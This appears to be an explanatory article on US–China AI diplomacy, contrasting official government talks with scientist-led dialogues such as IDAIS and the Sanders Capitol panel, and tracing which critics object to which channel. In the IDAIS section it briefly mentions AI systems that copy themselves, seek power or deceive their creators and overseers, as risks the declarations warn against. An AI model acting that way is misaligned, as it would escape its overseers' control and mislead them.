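# Why some China hawks accept official US–China AI talks but distrust scientist-led dialogues

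## What are official AI talks, and what are scientist-led dialogues?

The United States and China discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in official talks and in scientist-led dialogues. Government officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and will meet again under an agreement that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in 2026. Scientists, scholars and former officials from both countries have held their own dialogues on AI since about 2018, without their governments, and cannot make promises on a government's behalf.

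Some Americans who see Beijing as an adversary accept the government talks but object to the private ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the clearest recent example. He attacked a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held with two Chinese scientists in April 2026, and later became a leading advocate of the official dialogue. Hardly anyone states this preference as a general rule, so one has to infer it from remarks about particular meetings, which differ a good deal in who attends and what they produce.

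### The tracks

Diplomats call official talks Track 1. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, classifies a policy meeting that includes anyone other than serving officials as Track 1.5 if some serving officials take part, and as Track 2 if none do. The definitions below follow *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, by staff of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

| | Track 1 | Track 1.5 | Track 2 |
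| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who attends | Serving officials who speak for their governments | Outside experts, plus some serving officials in a private capacity | Scholars, scientists, former officials and other private citizens |
| Who authorises it | The two governments | Usually a private host; officials attend with their employers' knowledge | A private host, such as a think tank or university |
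| What the public learns | That the meeting took place, and usually each government's summary | Often very little | Whatever the host and guests agree to publish |
| What it can commit | The governments, if they so choose | Nobody | Nobody |

In Track 1 talks, the presidents decide that talks will happen, and each government then picks its own delegation. Such a meeting easily turns into a negotiation, according to *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who organise private dialogues. It can also end in a promise that scientists could not make for their governments, as when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

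Track 2 participants usually know their government's position well but don't have to defend it, and governments are free to ignore what they come up with. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has spent seven years in one of these dialogues, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about the results. He saw this as an advantage because participants can try out ideas that no official could risk proposing.

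The organisers of the main US–China dialogues on AI say openly that the meetings exist, but they tend to keep confidential who said what. Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They are undecided about publishing the guest list, and they think it neither possible nor desirable to hide the names from governments. They also concede that confidentiality can weaken accountability, and suspect that it may do more harm than good in talks between governments.

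Participants in Track 2 meetings also have contact with officials. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a series that met in the same month as the Geneva talks. The American team met with Pentagon officials before leaving and planned to do so again on its return. One member, a former senior official, described debriefing old colleagues over a beer. The team asked DefenseScoop to hold its article until the meeting was over.

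### IDAIS, the scientists' meetings

A scientist-led dialogue is a Track 2 meeting convened by researchers, who also make up most of the participants. Guest and colleagues had in mind a narrow version, whose participants would come from at least American and Chinese institutions, would not represent a government and would mostly have a technical background. They would discuss catastrophes that might result from very capable AI systems pursuing goals their makers never intended.

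The model for scientist-led dialogues was Pugwash, a series of conferences that began in 1957, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain discussed nuclear arms control. The case for inviting scientists is that technical questions more often have a right answer than political ones, so people from hostile countries can work on them together and may then cooperate on harder subjects. Guest and colleagues admit that Pugwash did not always work this way. Americans and Soviets brought their national loyalties with them, and some outsiders thought the conferences too friendly to communism while others thought them too hostile to it.

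The best-known scientist-led dialogue on AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, or IDAIS. Four computer scientists started it in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings. Its chief executive, Fynn Heide, is one of the three people who wrote the guide, so it draws on direct experience of such dialogues but is not a neutral assessment of their value.

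Most accounts list four meetings, held near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. A fifth has since taken place in London, as reported in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

Each meeting ended with a public statement, which is what most sets IDAIS apart from other Track 2 work. In Beijing the signatories proposed "red lines": developers should not build systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Venice they called AI safety a global public good and asked states to set it aside as an area for cooperation. The Shanghai statement was about AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them. In London the signatories turned to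 misuse, warning that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states now possess.

Some signatories work outside the US and China, and some are not scientists. Bengio works in Canada, as does Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner who has taken part. The Venice signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, as well as the chief scientist of the Chinese AI company Zhipu. The organisers also want officials to hear the results. In both Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists took their statement to senior Chinese officials after signing it.

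### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy run a much quieter dialogue on AI in national security. It deals more with autonomous weapons, military accidents and nuclear command than with the long-run dangers that IDAIS focuses on. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection by the Tsinghua side, reports fourteen rounds since October 2019.

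The participants are mostly policy experts and former officials. Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House and now takes part for Brookings, has defined Track 2 dialogues as those between former officials and experts with no government affiliation. The teams stay mostly the same between rounds, and they meet in third countries, or online during the pandemic, according to a Brookings (2025) event transcript. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private, have funded the dialogue.

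Both teams deliberately kept a low profile. In Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the American organisers explain that this was partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly. The teams' joint publications are very different from IDAIS declarations. One example is a glossary. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams worked through six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions their governments had already published rather than writing compromise definitions. Each team also issues its own reports.

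Both series continued while the official talks were halted. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke describes a two-year halt in official engagement on AI safety. IDAIS met three times during that period.

### Public panels

A public panel is not a dialogue in the diplomatic sense, even when the speakers are the same scientists. Panelists talk to an audience, anyone can check afterwards what they said, and they don't draft a joint text or agree to meet again. Sanders's panel was of this kind.

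Public panels and closed dialogues are easy to confuse because the same people take part in both. In the summer of 2026, Edelman shared a stage with Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre at a United Nations conference in Geneva to talk about the closed dialogue in which they both take part. Anyone in the hall could listen, whereas the dialogue's fourteen rounds were private. The worry about giving Chinese speakers an American audience therefore applies much more to panels, while the worry about what people might let slip in private applies more to closed dialogues.

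### How many there have been

There is no agreed count of unofficial AI dialogues with China, and published counts depend on what they include. The most careful is from May 2024. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, drew on a database that found eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022 that focused on AI. Only two were mainly about the safety of the most advanced systems. The report put the number of unofficial US–China dialogues on all subjects at more than forty. Foreign-policy and military experts dominated the AI dialogues, with fewer academic scientists, so scientist-led dialogues were a small minority, at least in 2024.

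In September 2026, Thorbecke put the number of such discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023 at a dozen. She doesn't say whether she is counting series or single meetings, but she probably means series. IDAIS has met five times since October 2023, and Brookings and Tsinghua have held at least six rounds since February 2024, so those two series alone account for at least eleven meetings.

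The boundaries of the category are also unclear. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private American group, co-hosts a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy, which held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. According to the committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025), participants discussed AI alongside semiconductors and mobile networks, so the series could be counted as an AI dialogue or not. Johnny Walsh of USIP has also pointed out that people now apply the "track 2" label to academic exchanges that have always taken place. There are roughly a dozen series, perhaps a few of them led by scientists.

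### "Unofficial" in China

Track 2 participants by definition speak for themselves, though they may still have government connections, as many of the Americans do. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than the American participants. They reason that the Chinese state probably has more political influence over its universities and companies than the American government has over its own.

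They give the example of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer of AI models that receives money from the central and city governments. They call it a quasi-government organisation and see no clear American equivalent. The academy partnered with the Safe AI Forum on the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an announcement by the research group FAR.AI.

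Guest and colleagues think Chinese participants' closeness to their government may limit what they can say and leave foreigners unsure whose view they are hearing. They don't see this as a reason to exclude Chinese scientists, and note that Soviet scientists at Pugwash were also closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. Critics of the dialogues make the same observation about Chinese scientists but draw a harsher conclusion.

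### China hawks

In American politics, a China hawk is someone who sees the Chinese government as an adversary and favours pressure over accommodation. Hawks who share this view can still disagree about whether to talk to Beijing, and through whom.

Thorbecke writes that the prevailing assumption is that cooperation with Beijing on the gravest AI risks is impossible. Someone who firmly believes this could conclude that the two countries shouldn't talk about AI at all. They would have little reason to support official talks in Geneva, and even less to support scientist-led dialogues in Shanghai.

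Some people who distrust Beijing want both channels anyway. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, took part in the Thailand series. He may not call himself a hawk, but a hawk could adopt his argument without giving up any hawkish views. He told DefenseScoop that he could be cynical too and went into every meeting "with my eyes wide open". He couldn't see why anyone would refuse private talks that might inform the official ones when autonomous weapons and nuclear command were at stake.

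Some hawks fall in between and accept only official talks, because they think the private meetings do harm. Their objection differs from a milder complaint, which Hass says he has heard both in government and since leaving it, that people outside government can't achieve much. Someone who thinks Track 2 is a waste of time may still have no objection to it. Guest and colleagues anticipated the stronger objection in 2023, when they warned organisers that outsiders might accuse participants of improper dealings with an adversary, and that officials might see the meetings as unauthorised attempts to influence foreign policy.

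## Who accepts official talks but objects to the scientists' meetings?

Scott Bessent comes closest to holding both views. His attack on Senator Bernie Sanders's panel and a television interview in which he promoted AI talks between the two governments were only two weeks apart. Most of the panel's other critics didn't mention official talks when they attacked it, and one rejected working with China on AI at all. Several people who supported official talks were speaking only about governments. The combined position therefore comes mostly from putting together remarks by different people.

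### The panel of 29 April

Sanders, an independent from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, held the panel at the Capitol. Anyone could watch it live online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, spoke alongside him. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan, a science-policy scholar at Tsinghua University, joined by video from China. Zeng and Xue also help shape Chinese AI policy through state committees.

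All four speakers agreed that Geoffrey Hinton is not exaggerating when he puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Tegmark made the sharpest criticism of American policy, saying that the United States regulates sandwiches more than AI. He also rejected the argument that Americans must put up with harmful products because China might otherwise get ahead.

The Chinese guests spoke in more general terms. Zeng said that nobody yet has a practical way to keep superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, from causing a catastrophe. He noted that he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence. Xue spent much of his time answering Sanders's question about China's AI rules. He called a race between the two countries an "inaccurate narrative" and suggested that their scientists develop safety standards and protocols together.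 Neither man proposes an American law in the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

In March, however, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes wider rules for the technology. Sanders's office said the bill would slow AI development. At the panel, he complained that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the danger. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists. So he was arguing for cooperation with China and for domestic regulation at the same event, and his critics attacked both.

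In Beijing, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, where Xue is dean, also described the event differently. Its *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) called it a "joint warning" by scholars from the two countries. The transcript reads more like a hearing, in which Sanders asked questions and the guests answered them one at a time.

### What the critics said

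Much of the criticism came before the panel started, so it was about the invitation and Sanders's known views.

Bessent complained in a post that Sanders had asked "foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He saw the real danger in "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard" (both quoted in Responsible Statecraft, *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*). Neither remark is specifically about China, and taken literally, both would also apply to a panel of European regulators, though the Chinese guests presumably prompted him to write.

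Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, told Fox News (2026) that he respected Senator Sanders's concerns about AI but found them overstated. He said Americans should be asking about child safety and lost jobs, but should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party in those discussions". Because he was willing to have much the same conversation among Americans, his is the clearest objection to the guests themselves.

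Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, complained about a lack of reciprocity. Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up whose founders had moved to Singapore, and had kept the founders from leaving China during the review. Harrigan wrote that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" while America decided how to handle AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the Chinese involvement "concerning", according to Stoll's Daily Wire article *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, which presents the panel mainly as a campaign to hold back American AI.

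Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, went further than any of them. He said in a Fox Business interview that Sanders is a threat to national security, according to the news aggregator Particle News, which paraphrases the remark without quoting it. Particle News also reports that there was no public finding of an intelligence breach. Its summary is too short to show whether Crawford was referring to the Chinese guests, the data-centre bill, or both.

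Longer arguments came later. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's idea of AI cooperation a "fantasy" and "dangerous" in a headline. According to Pekingnology, the board noted in the editorial that the two Chinese academics had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. In the transcript, Xue lists the UN among existing efforts that he calls fragmented and not effective enough.

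Joe Grogan, who advised President Trump on domestic policy in 2019 and 2020, wrote in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China's AI Czars to Washington* that "the platforming of representatives from our greatest adversary was quite enough". He spent most of the column on data centres, arguing that China would set the rules for AI if America stopped building them. He didn't mention official talks.

Jack Butler, in a Wall Street Journal column that the conservative blog Power Line reposted in *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026), asked whether America should collaborate with China on AI and answered "No." He cites the Chinese government's surveillance and repression, its probable part in causing the pandemic, and its ambition to displace the United States. These objections all concern the government, so they count against official talks at least as much as against a panel of academics. He may still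 allow for an exception, since he concedes that Washington and Moscow limited nuclear weapons to some extent during the Cold War, and credits American force with making the Soviets comply.

Two articles by people at the American Enterprise Institute, another conservative think tank, criticised the same event on different grounds. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, called Sanders's decision to host the Chinese guests "baffling". He thought it absurd to take lessons in AI ethics from one of the world's worst abusers of human rights, and linked the panel to covert Chinese posts about data centres. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, saw the panel as part of a Chinese diplomatic campaign to shape the world's AI rules, noting that a Chinese vice minister promoted China's role at the United Nations a week later.

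Wong and Fedasiuk, however, recommended more contact. They want the United States to take part in the international bodies where countries discuss AI rules and argue for its own interests there, instead of working only with like-minded countries. Fedasiuk used to advise the State Department on relations with China. Their article doesn't discuss the talks between Washington and Beijing, so listing either of them as a supporter of those talks would be a guess. But they clearly worry about Chinese influence and don't want Americans to avoid Chinese representatives.

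### Bessent and the official talks

On 14 May, during the presidents' summit in Beijing, Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". The delegations were discussing guardrails and planned a protocol to keep terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors away from the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent called it "of utmost importance" that America keep its lead over China, and attributed Beijing's interest in talks to that lead. He doubted that the two sides would be having the same discussions "if they were this far ahead of us" (Domino Theory, *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*).

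He soon became the main American figure in the talks. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that he would lead the American delegation. On 10 November, a week before he was due to travel to China with Trump, he presented the official dialogue to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said it would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He added that his audience should "harbor no illusions" about the countries' differences (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

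In October 2025, delegates to the Track 2 dialogue of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private group, asked both countries to keep up or increase the number of such meetings as a step towards official ones. They also wanted leading AI companies and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on losing control of AI, free from political pressure between the two countries. They warned against "government-only dialogues" that lose touch with industry, according to the agreement the committee published.

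So Bessent explained the official channel to an organisation that had publicly asked for more unofficial talks. This is weak evidence of what he thinks of such talks. Cabinet members often speak to private groups, and speaking to the committee doesn't commit him to what its delegates recommended in Beijing. The Reuters report includes no comment from him on the committee's own meetings. Still, someone who thought any private contact with Chinese experts was improper might have been more careful about which groups he spoke to.

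Bessent is also a doubtful example of a China hawk. In the same speech he said that he wanted to "build a constructive relationship" with Beijing, and that the United States aimed to reduce its risks in trade with China without ending that trade. This suggests that he does not favour pressure over accommodation on every issue. He sounds more hawkish on AI, where he sees China as the main rival.

His two stances are consistent if he cares most about who makes the rules. His concern in April was that another country would set the standard, and his reason for accepting talks in May was that America was ahead. On this reading, he objects to Sanders inviting Chinese voices into a debate about American regulation but accepts official talks because Americans enter them from a stronger position. He also thinks safety measures shouldn't hold back American companies. He told CNBC that he didn't want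 to "stifle innovation", which Sanders's bill would do deliberately. I give these two motives more weight than any general dislike of scientists meeting, but this is an inference, because he doesn't compare the two channels in any of these remarks.

There is also some tension in accepting official talks but objecting to the scientists' meetings. In an exchange of best practices, Chinese officials will presumably tell American ones how they think companies should test their models. Xue's proposal at the panel, that scientists from both countries work on safety standards and protocols, was fairly similar in content. The main differences are that Bessent's delegation can ignore whatever it hears and isn't trying to get a bill through Congress.

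The Treasury secretary's support for the talks may reflect the administration's policy more than his own opinion, since Trump decided to hold them and the secretary, who will lead the delegation, has to defend them. He is less likely to have changed his mind when the summit came up. Sanders told the panel's audience that Trump and Xi were expected to discuss AI safety, so that possibility was already public on the day of the event.

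### Sanders's reply

Before the panel began, Sanders answered Bessent and Andreessen by telling reporters that if Trump could sit down with Xi, "leading scientists in America can sit down with leading scientists in China" and discuss how to work together. He added that the countries could compete and still cooperate to keep AI from threatening humanity, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

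This is a good answer to Sobolik, though Sanders wasn't addressing him. If it is wrong to discuss AI with an adversary, a president who does so in Beijing deserves the same criticism. He arguably deserves more, because he is talking to Xi, who leads the Chinese Communist Party, rather than to two academics.

The reply is a weaker answer to Bessent. He had said that foreigners shouldn't tell Americans how to regulate AI, not that scientists may not meet, and Trump wasn't going to Beijing for advice on American law. A president can also bargain, while a panel of scientists has nothing to offer or withhold. A hawk can therefore accept that Trump may meet Xi and still think that a senator shouldn't bring Chinese academics into a campaign for his own bill. But the reply does show that a hawk who objects to the scientists' meetings needs a reason other than that they involve talking to Chinese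 people about AI.

Sanders himself supports both channels. On 11 May, before the summit, he welcomed the official talks in a statement from his office, *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He wanted Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and draw up red lines for dangerous AI behaviour, and to move towards a treaty banning superintelligence. He cited as a precedent the nuclear arms control that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated. He thinks the two governments should authorise the scientists' work and build on it, and that official talks cannot replace it.

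MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose a more cautious version of this idea in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want the official dialogue to stay a modest exchange of technical practices, without a negotiated deal, and each government to send technical experts along with its senior officials. Scientists would still meet, but as part of a delegation. This might satisfy a hawk who worries that nobody supervises the private meetings, but not one who, like Butler, distrusts the government on the other side.

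### Who has spoken about which channel

Most of the Americans who supported official talks that spring had not taken part in the argument about the panel. Three senators discussed the planned government channel. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, told Semafor that the two countries needed some dialogue to settle the parameters for AI. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and thought the talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property.

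Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked on chip export controls on China in the Biden administration. He believes Beijing sees America's wish for talks as a chance to win concessions, but he supports a narrow dialogue on AI safety if Washington tightens its export controls at the same time. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes the talks but advises against signing anything, arguing that a formal agreement can end up binding only the side that honours it.

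Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which tries to interest conservatives in the subject. In Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*, he called the Chinese Communist Party "our adversary" and said the US government must talk to China "from a position of strength". Like McGuire, he assumes the two countries are rivals and thinks the US should therefore prepare for talks, whereas Butler thinks the rivalry is a reason to refuse them.

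A Townhall (2026) column published on the day of the Beijing summit made a similar case. The writer wanted the presidents to acknowledge a shared AI risk in one sentence of their joint statement and each to appoint an official to work out the details. The writer argued that the 2024 Geneva talks produced nothing because the United States lacked leverage, which it now has. Townhall also published Grogan's attack on the panel, so its readers could have seen both the case for official talks and the case against the scientists' meetings, though neither writer made both.

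The table covers only the remarks described above, and some of these people may have said more elsewhere.

| | On the Sanders panel | On official US–China AI talks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scott Bessent | Objected to foreigners advising on American regulation | Supports them and speaks for them |
| Michael Sobolik | Objected to discussing AI with the Chinese Communist Party | Doesn't mention them |
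| Rick Crawford | Reportedly called Sanders a threat to national security | Doesn't mention them |
| Pat Harrigan | Objected to giving China a say | Doesn't mention them |
| Marc Andreessen | Called the Chinese involvement concerning | Doesn't mention them |
| Joe Grogan | Objected to the guests, and at more length to the data-centre bill | Doesn't mention them |
| Washington Post editorial board | Called Sanders's approach a dangerous fantasy | Unclear from the published quotations |
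| Michael Rosen | Called the invitation baffling | Doesn't mention them |
| Jack Butler | Objected | Rejects collaboration with China on AI in general |
| Audrye Wong and Ryan Fedasiuk | Saw it as part of a Chinese diplomatic campaign | Want more American activity in international bodies, but don't discuss the bilateral talks |
| Chris McGuire | Doesn't mention it | Supports narrow talks alongside tighter chip controls |
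| James Lankford | Doesn't mention it | Supports them |
| R Street Institute | Doesn't mention it | Welcomes them, but without formal agreements |
| Brendan Steinhauser | Offers no opinion of it | Accepts them from a position of strength |
| Andy Kim | Doesn't mention it | Open to them |
| Richard Blumenthal | Doesn't mention it | Wary of them |
| Bernie Sanders | Hosted it | Welcomes them |

Only Bessent has his own entries fitting both sides of the pattern, and his objection concerns a public event organised by a politician. It does not cover closed meetings between researchers. Grogan, who served in Trump's first administration, may well support Trump's talks, and McGuire may well disapprove of the panel, but these are guesses. Similar guesses about Wong and Fedasiuk could be wrong. Their criticism of the panel might suggest that they want less contact with Beijing in international bodies,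 but they want more.

### Was the quarrel about dialogue or about regulation?

I think opposition to regulation explains more of the criticism of the panel than objections to its two foreign guests, though both played a part. Critics kept bringing up the data-centre bill when arguing about the guests. Much of the Fox News report is about the bill, including an objection from Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, who called the moratorium "idiocy" and said it would give China an edge. Grogan's column and Rosen's article are also mainly about data centres. Many people who disliked the panel would have opposed what Sanders was asking for even if all four speakers had been American.

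None of the articles attacking the panel mentions IDAIS or the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, two unofficial dialogues that were already running, even though IDAIS had published red lines that would restrict AI companies more than anything Xue proposed at the Capitol. The critics may not mind such meetings, or they may not have heard of them, because closed meetings abroad get much less attention than a senator's livestream, so I wouldn't treat their silence as approval.

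The guests' later remarks also gave Bessent's complaint some basis, though they recommended no American law. The usual argument against regulating American AI companies is that the United States could lose a race with China. When Xue told congressional staff that there was no such race, he was weakening that argument, whether or not he meant to influence a vote. Stopping superintelligence, as Zeng wants, would also restrict American companies most, since they lead the field.

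For a few critics, though, the Chinese guests were the main problem. Sobolik would have welcomed a discussion of AI's harms without them. Harrigan's complaint about Manus is unrelated to how strictly Congress should regulate AI. According to Responsible Statecraft, worry about AI's existential risk was growing among Trump's supporters as well as on the left. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, has called AI one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have proposed limits on its use in fields such as medicine. Yet Sanders was the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation. Distrust of China probably kept some of the others from joining him, though this evidence is indirect and they may have had other priorities.

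Some of these objections apply to the scientists' own meetings more than others. Bessent objected to a debate over American rules in front of an American audience, so his objection would hardly apply to a closed session in Venice or Shanghai. Grogan's complaint about giving Chinese speakers a platform also applies only if there is an audience. Sobolik's objection depends only on who the other participants are, so it applies equally to closed and public meetings. It also applies to official talks, where the Chinese participants represent the government itself, but he didn't say whether he would make an exception for those.

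## What have the official talks achieved, and why do hawks accept them?

The two governments have agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, continue talking about AI, and set up a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents. Bessent says they have also agreed to keep humans involved in other military decisions, but China's account of that agreement is much vaguer. Hawks who accept the official talks can point out that the United States has given up very little under these agreements so far. For the same reason, it is hard to show that the agreements have changed what either country does.

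### The case for leaving it to officials

None of the hawks described above has made a complete argument for preferring officials to scientists. The strongest version of that argument has to combine their remarks with the fact that officials have powers that scientists lack.

American officials answer to an elected president, and Congress can demand to know what they agreed to, whereas a professor who makes an unwise proposal in Shanghai answers at most to his university. It is also clear that the Chinese officials speak for their government. Sobolik could use these differences to justify an exception for official talks. He could argue that if the Chinese Communist Party decides what Chinese AI companies may do, Americans may as well deal with the Party openly, through people whose job is to defend American interests.

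Officials can also commit their governments, which scientists can't. If Beijing breaks a promise, Washington can say so publicly and respond with sanctions or tighter export controls.

Officials with security clearances can compare what a Chinese delegate tells them with what American intelligence agencies know. They also know which American capabilities they mustn't discuss, while a scientist without a clearance may not know this. Former US officials have argued that AI safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This should appeal to hawks because it makes the talks a way to learn about a rival rather than a favour to it.

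Finally, governments control chip exports, tariffs and armed forces, and can use them as leverage. McGuire's proposal to pair narrow talks with tighter chip controls would make no sense for a meeting of academics. Bessent also assumes that the talks are a form of bargaining when he claims that Beijing is willing to talk because America is ahead.

These advantages are real, but they depend on officials using their powers. They also don't show that scientists' meetings do harm, and someone could recognize all these advantages and still want both channels.

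### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side, which also included the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. It included people from China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Party's foreign affairs office. The Chinese foreign ministry did not list either country's armed forces among the participants.

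The two governments published separate accounts of the exchange. Both called it constructive, but each mentioned only its own complaint. The White House said the Americans had described their approach to AI safety and raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (People's Republic of China). The Chinese foreign ministry said its delegation wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI sector.

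The Geneva talks do little to support the argument about leverage. American officials told reporters beforehand that technology controls were not up for negotiation, so they didn't intend to trade chips for safety commitments. The Chinese delegation was the one that brought up the chip controls. A hawk may well approve of the American position because it protected the controls, but it also gave Beijing less reason to return.

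The two sides held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, which shows how easily an unrelated dispute can stop official talks. After Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August, the Chinese government said the two sides would hold another round on AI at an appropriate time.

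The change of president probably contributed at least as much to Geneva's poor results as a lack of American leverage did, though the Townhall columnist who blamed leverage may be partly right. This is a drawback of accountability, because when officials serve elected leaders, an election can end a dialogue that nobody has decided to end. Hawks may not mind this much, since accountability also lets a new president drop a policy that voters have rejected.

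### The nuclear statement of November 2024

The clearest official result came six months after Geneva, at a meeting between Biden and Xi in Lima. The White House wrote that the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese foreign ministry reported both points in nearly the same words. No other official US–China agreement on AI is both this specific and confirmed in writing by both governments.

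The statement required nothing new of the United States. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. Xi's agreement in Lima therefore gave Washington something it had asked for in return for repeating its own policy, which makes it the best example a hawk could cite of what official talks can do.

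The statement is still a sentence in two summaries of a meeting, not a treaty, and no law obliges either president's successor to keep to it. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A military could comply with it while letting AI detect an incoming attack, rank the possible responses and recommend one within minutes, as long as a human remained in charge of the final order.

Neither country can check whether the other is complying. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show what software runs inside a command centre, and neither government would let the other's inspectors look. American intelligence might find out some of this, which supports the argument that officials have better information than scientists, but the public would probably never hear about it. A promise that can't be checked can still be worth making if both sides have their own reasons to keep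 it, and neither Washington nor Beijing has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a nuclear war.

### The lapse in 2025

Official talks on AI safety did not continue under Trump at first. He revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. His administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, was about winning a race, and it called for countering Chinese influence in the international bodies that set rules for AI. The plan treated AI diplomacy mainly as a contest with Beijing, which is close to what Bessent later said about Sanders's panel.

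Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 to settle a trade dispute. In its account of the meeting, the Chinese government listed AI among the areas with good prospects for cooperation. The White House focused its fact sheet on fentanyl, rare earths and farm exports. Beijing showed more public interest in AI talks that autumn than Washington did.

A hawk could say that Washington was right to wait until it was in a stronger position. The timing fits, because the administration resumed the talks in 2026 while claiming a clear lead. But the claim is hard to test, since the administration had also been busy with tariffs for most of the year, which may explain the delay.

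### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

Nearly four months after Bessent spoke of a protocol on terrorists and criminals at the Beijing summit of May 2026, Chinese officials were still saying very little about AI talks. On 7 September, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm that talks would take place within weeks. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied only that the two sides were keeping in touch on AI, according to Phoenix TV's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话* (2026).

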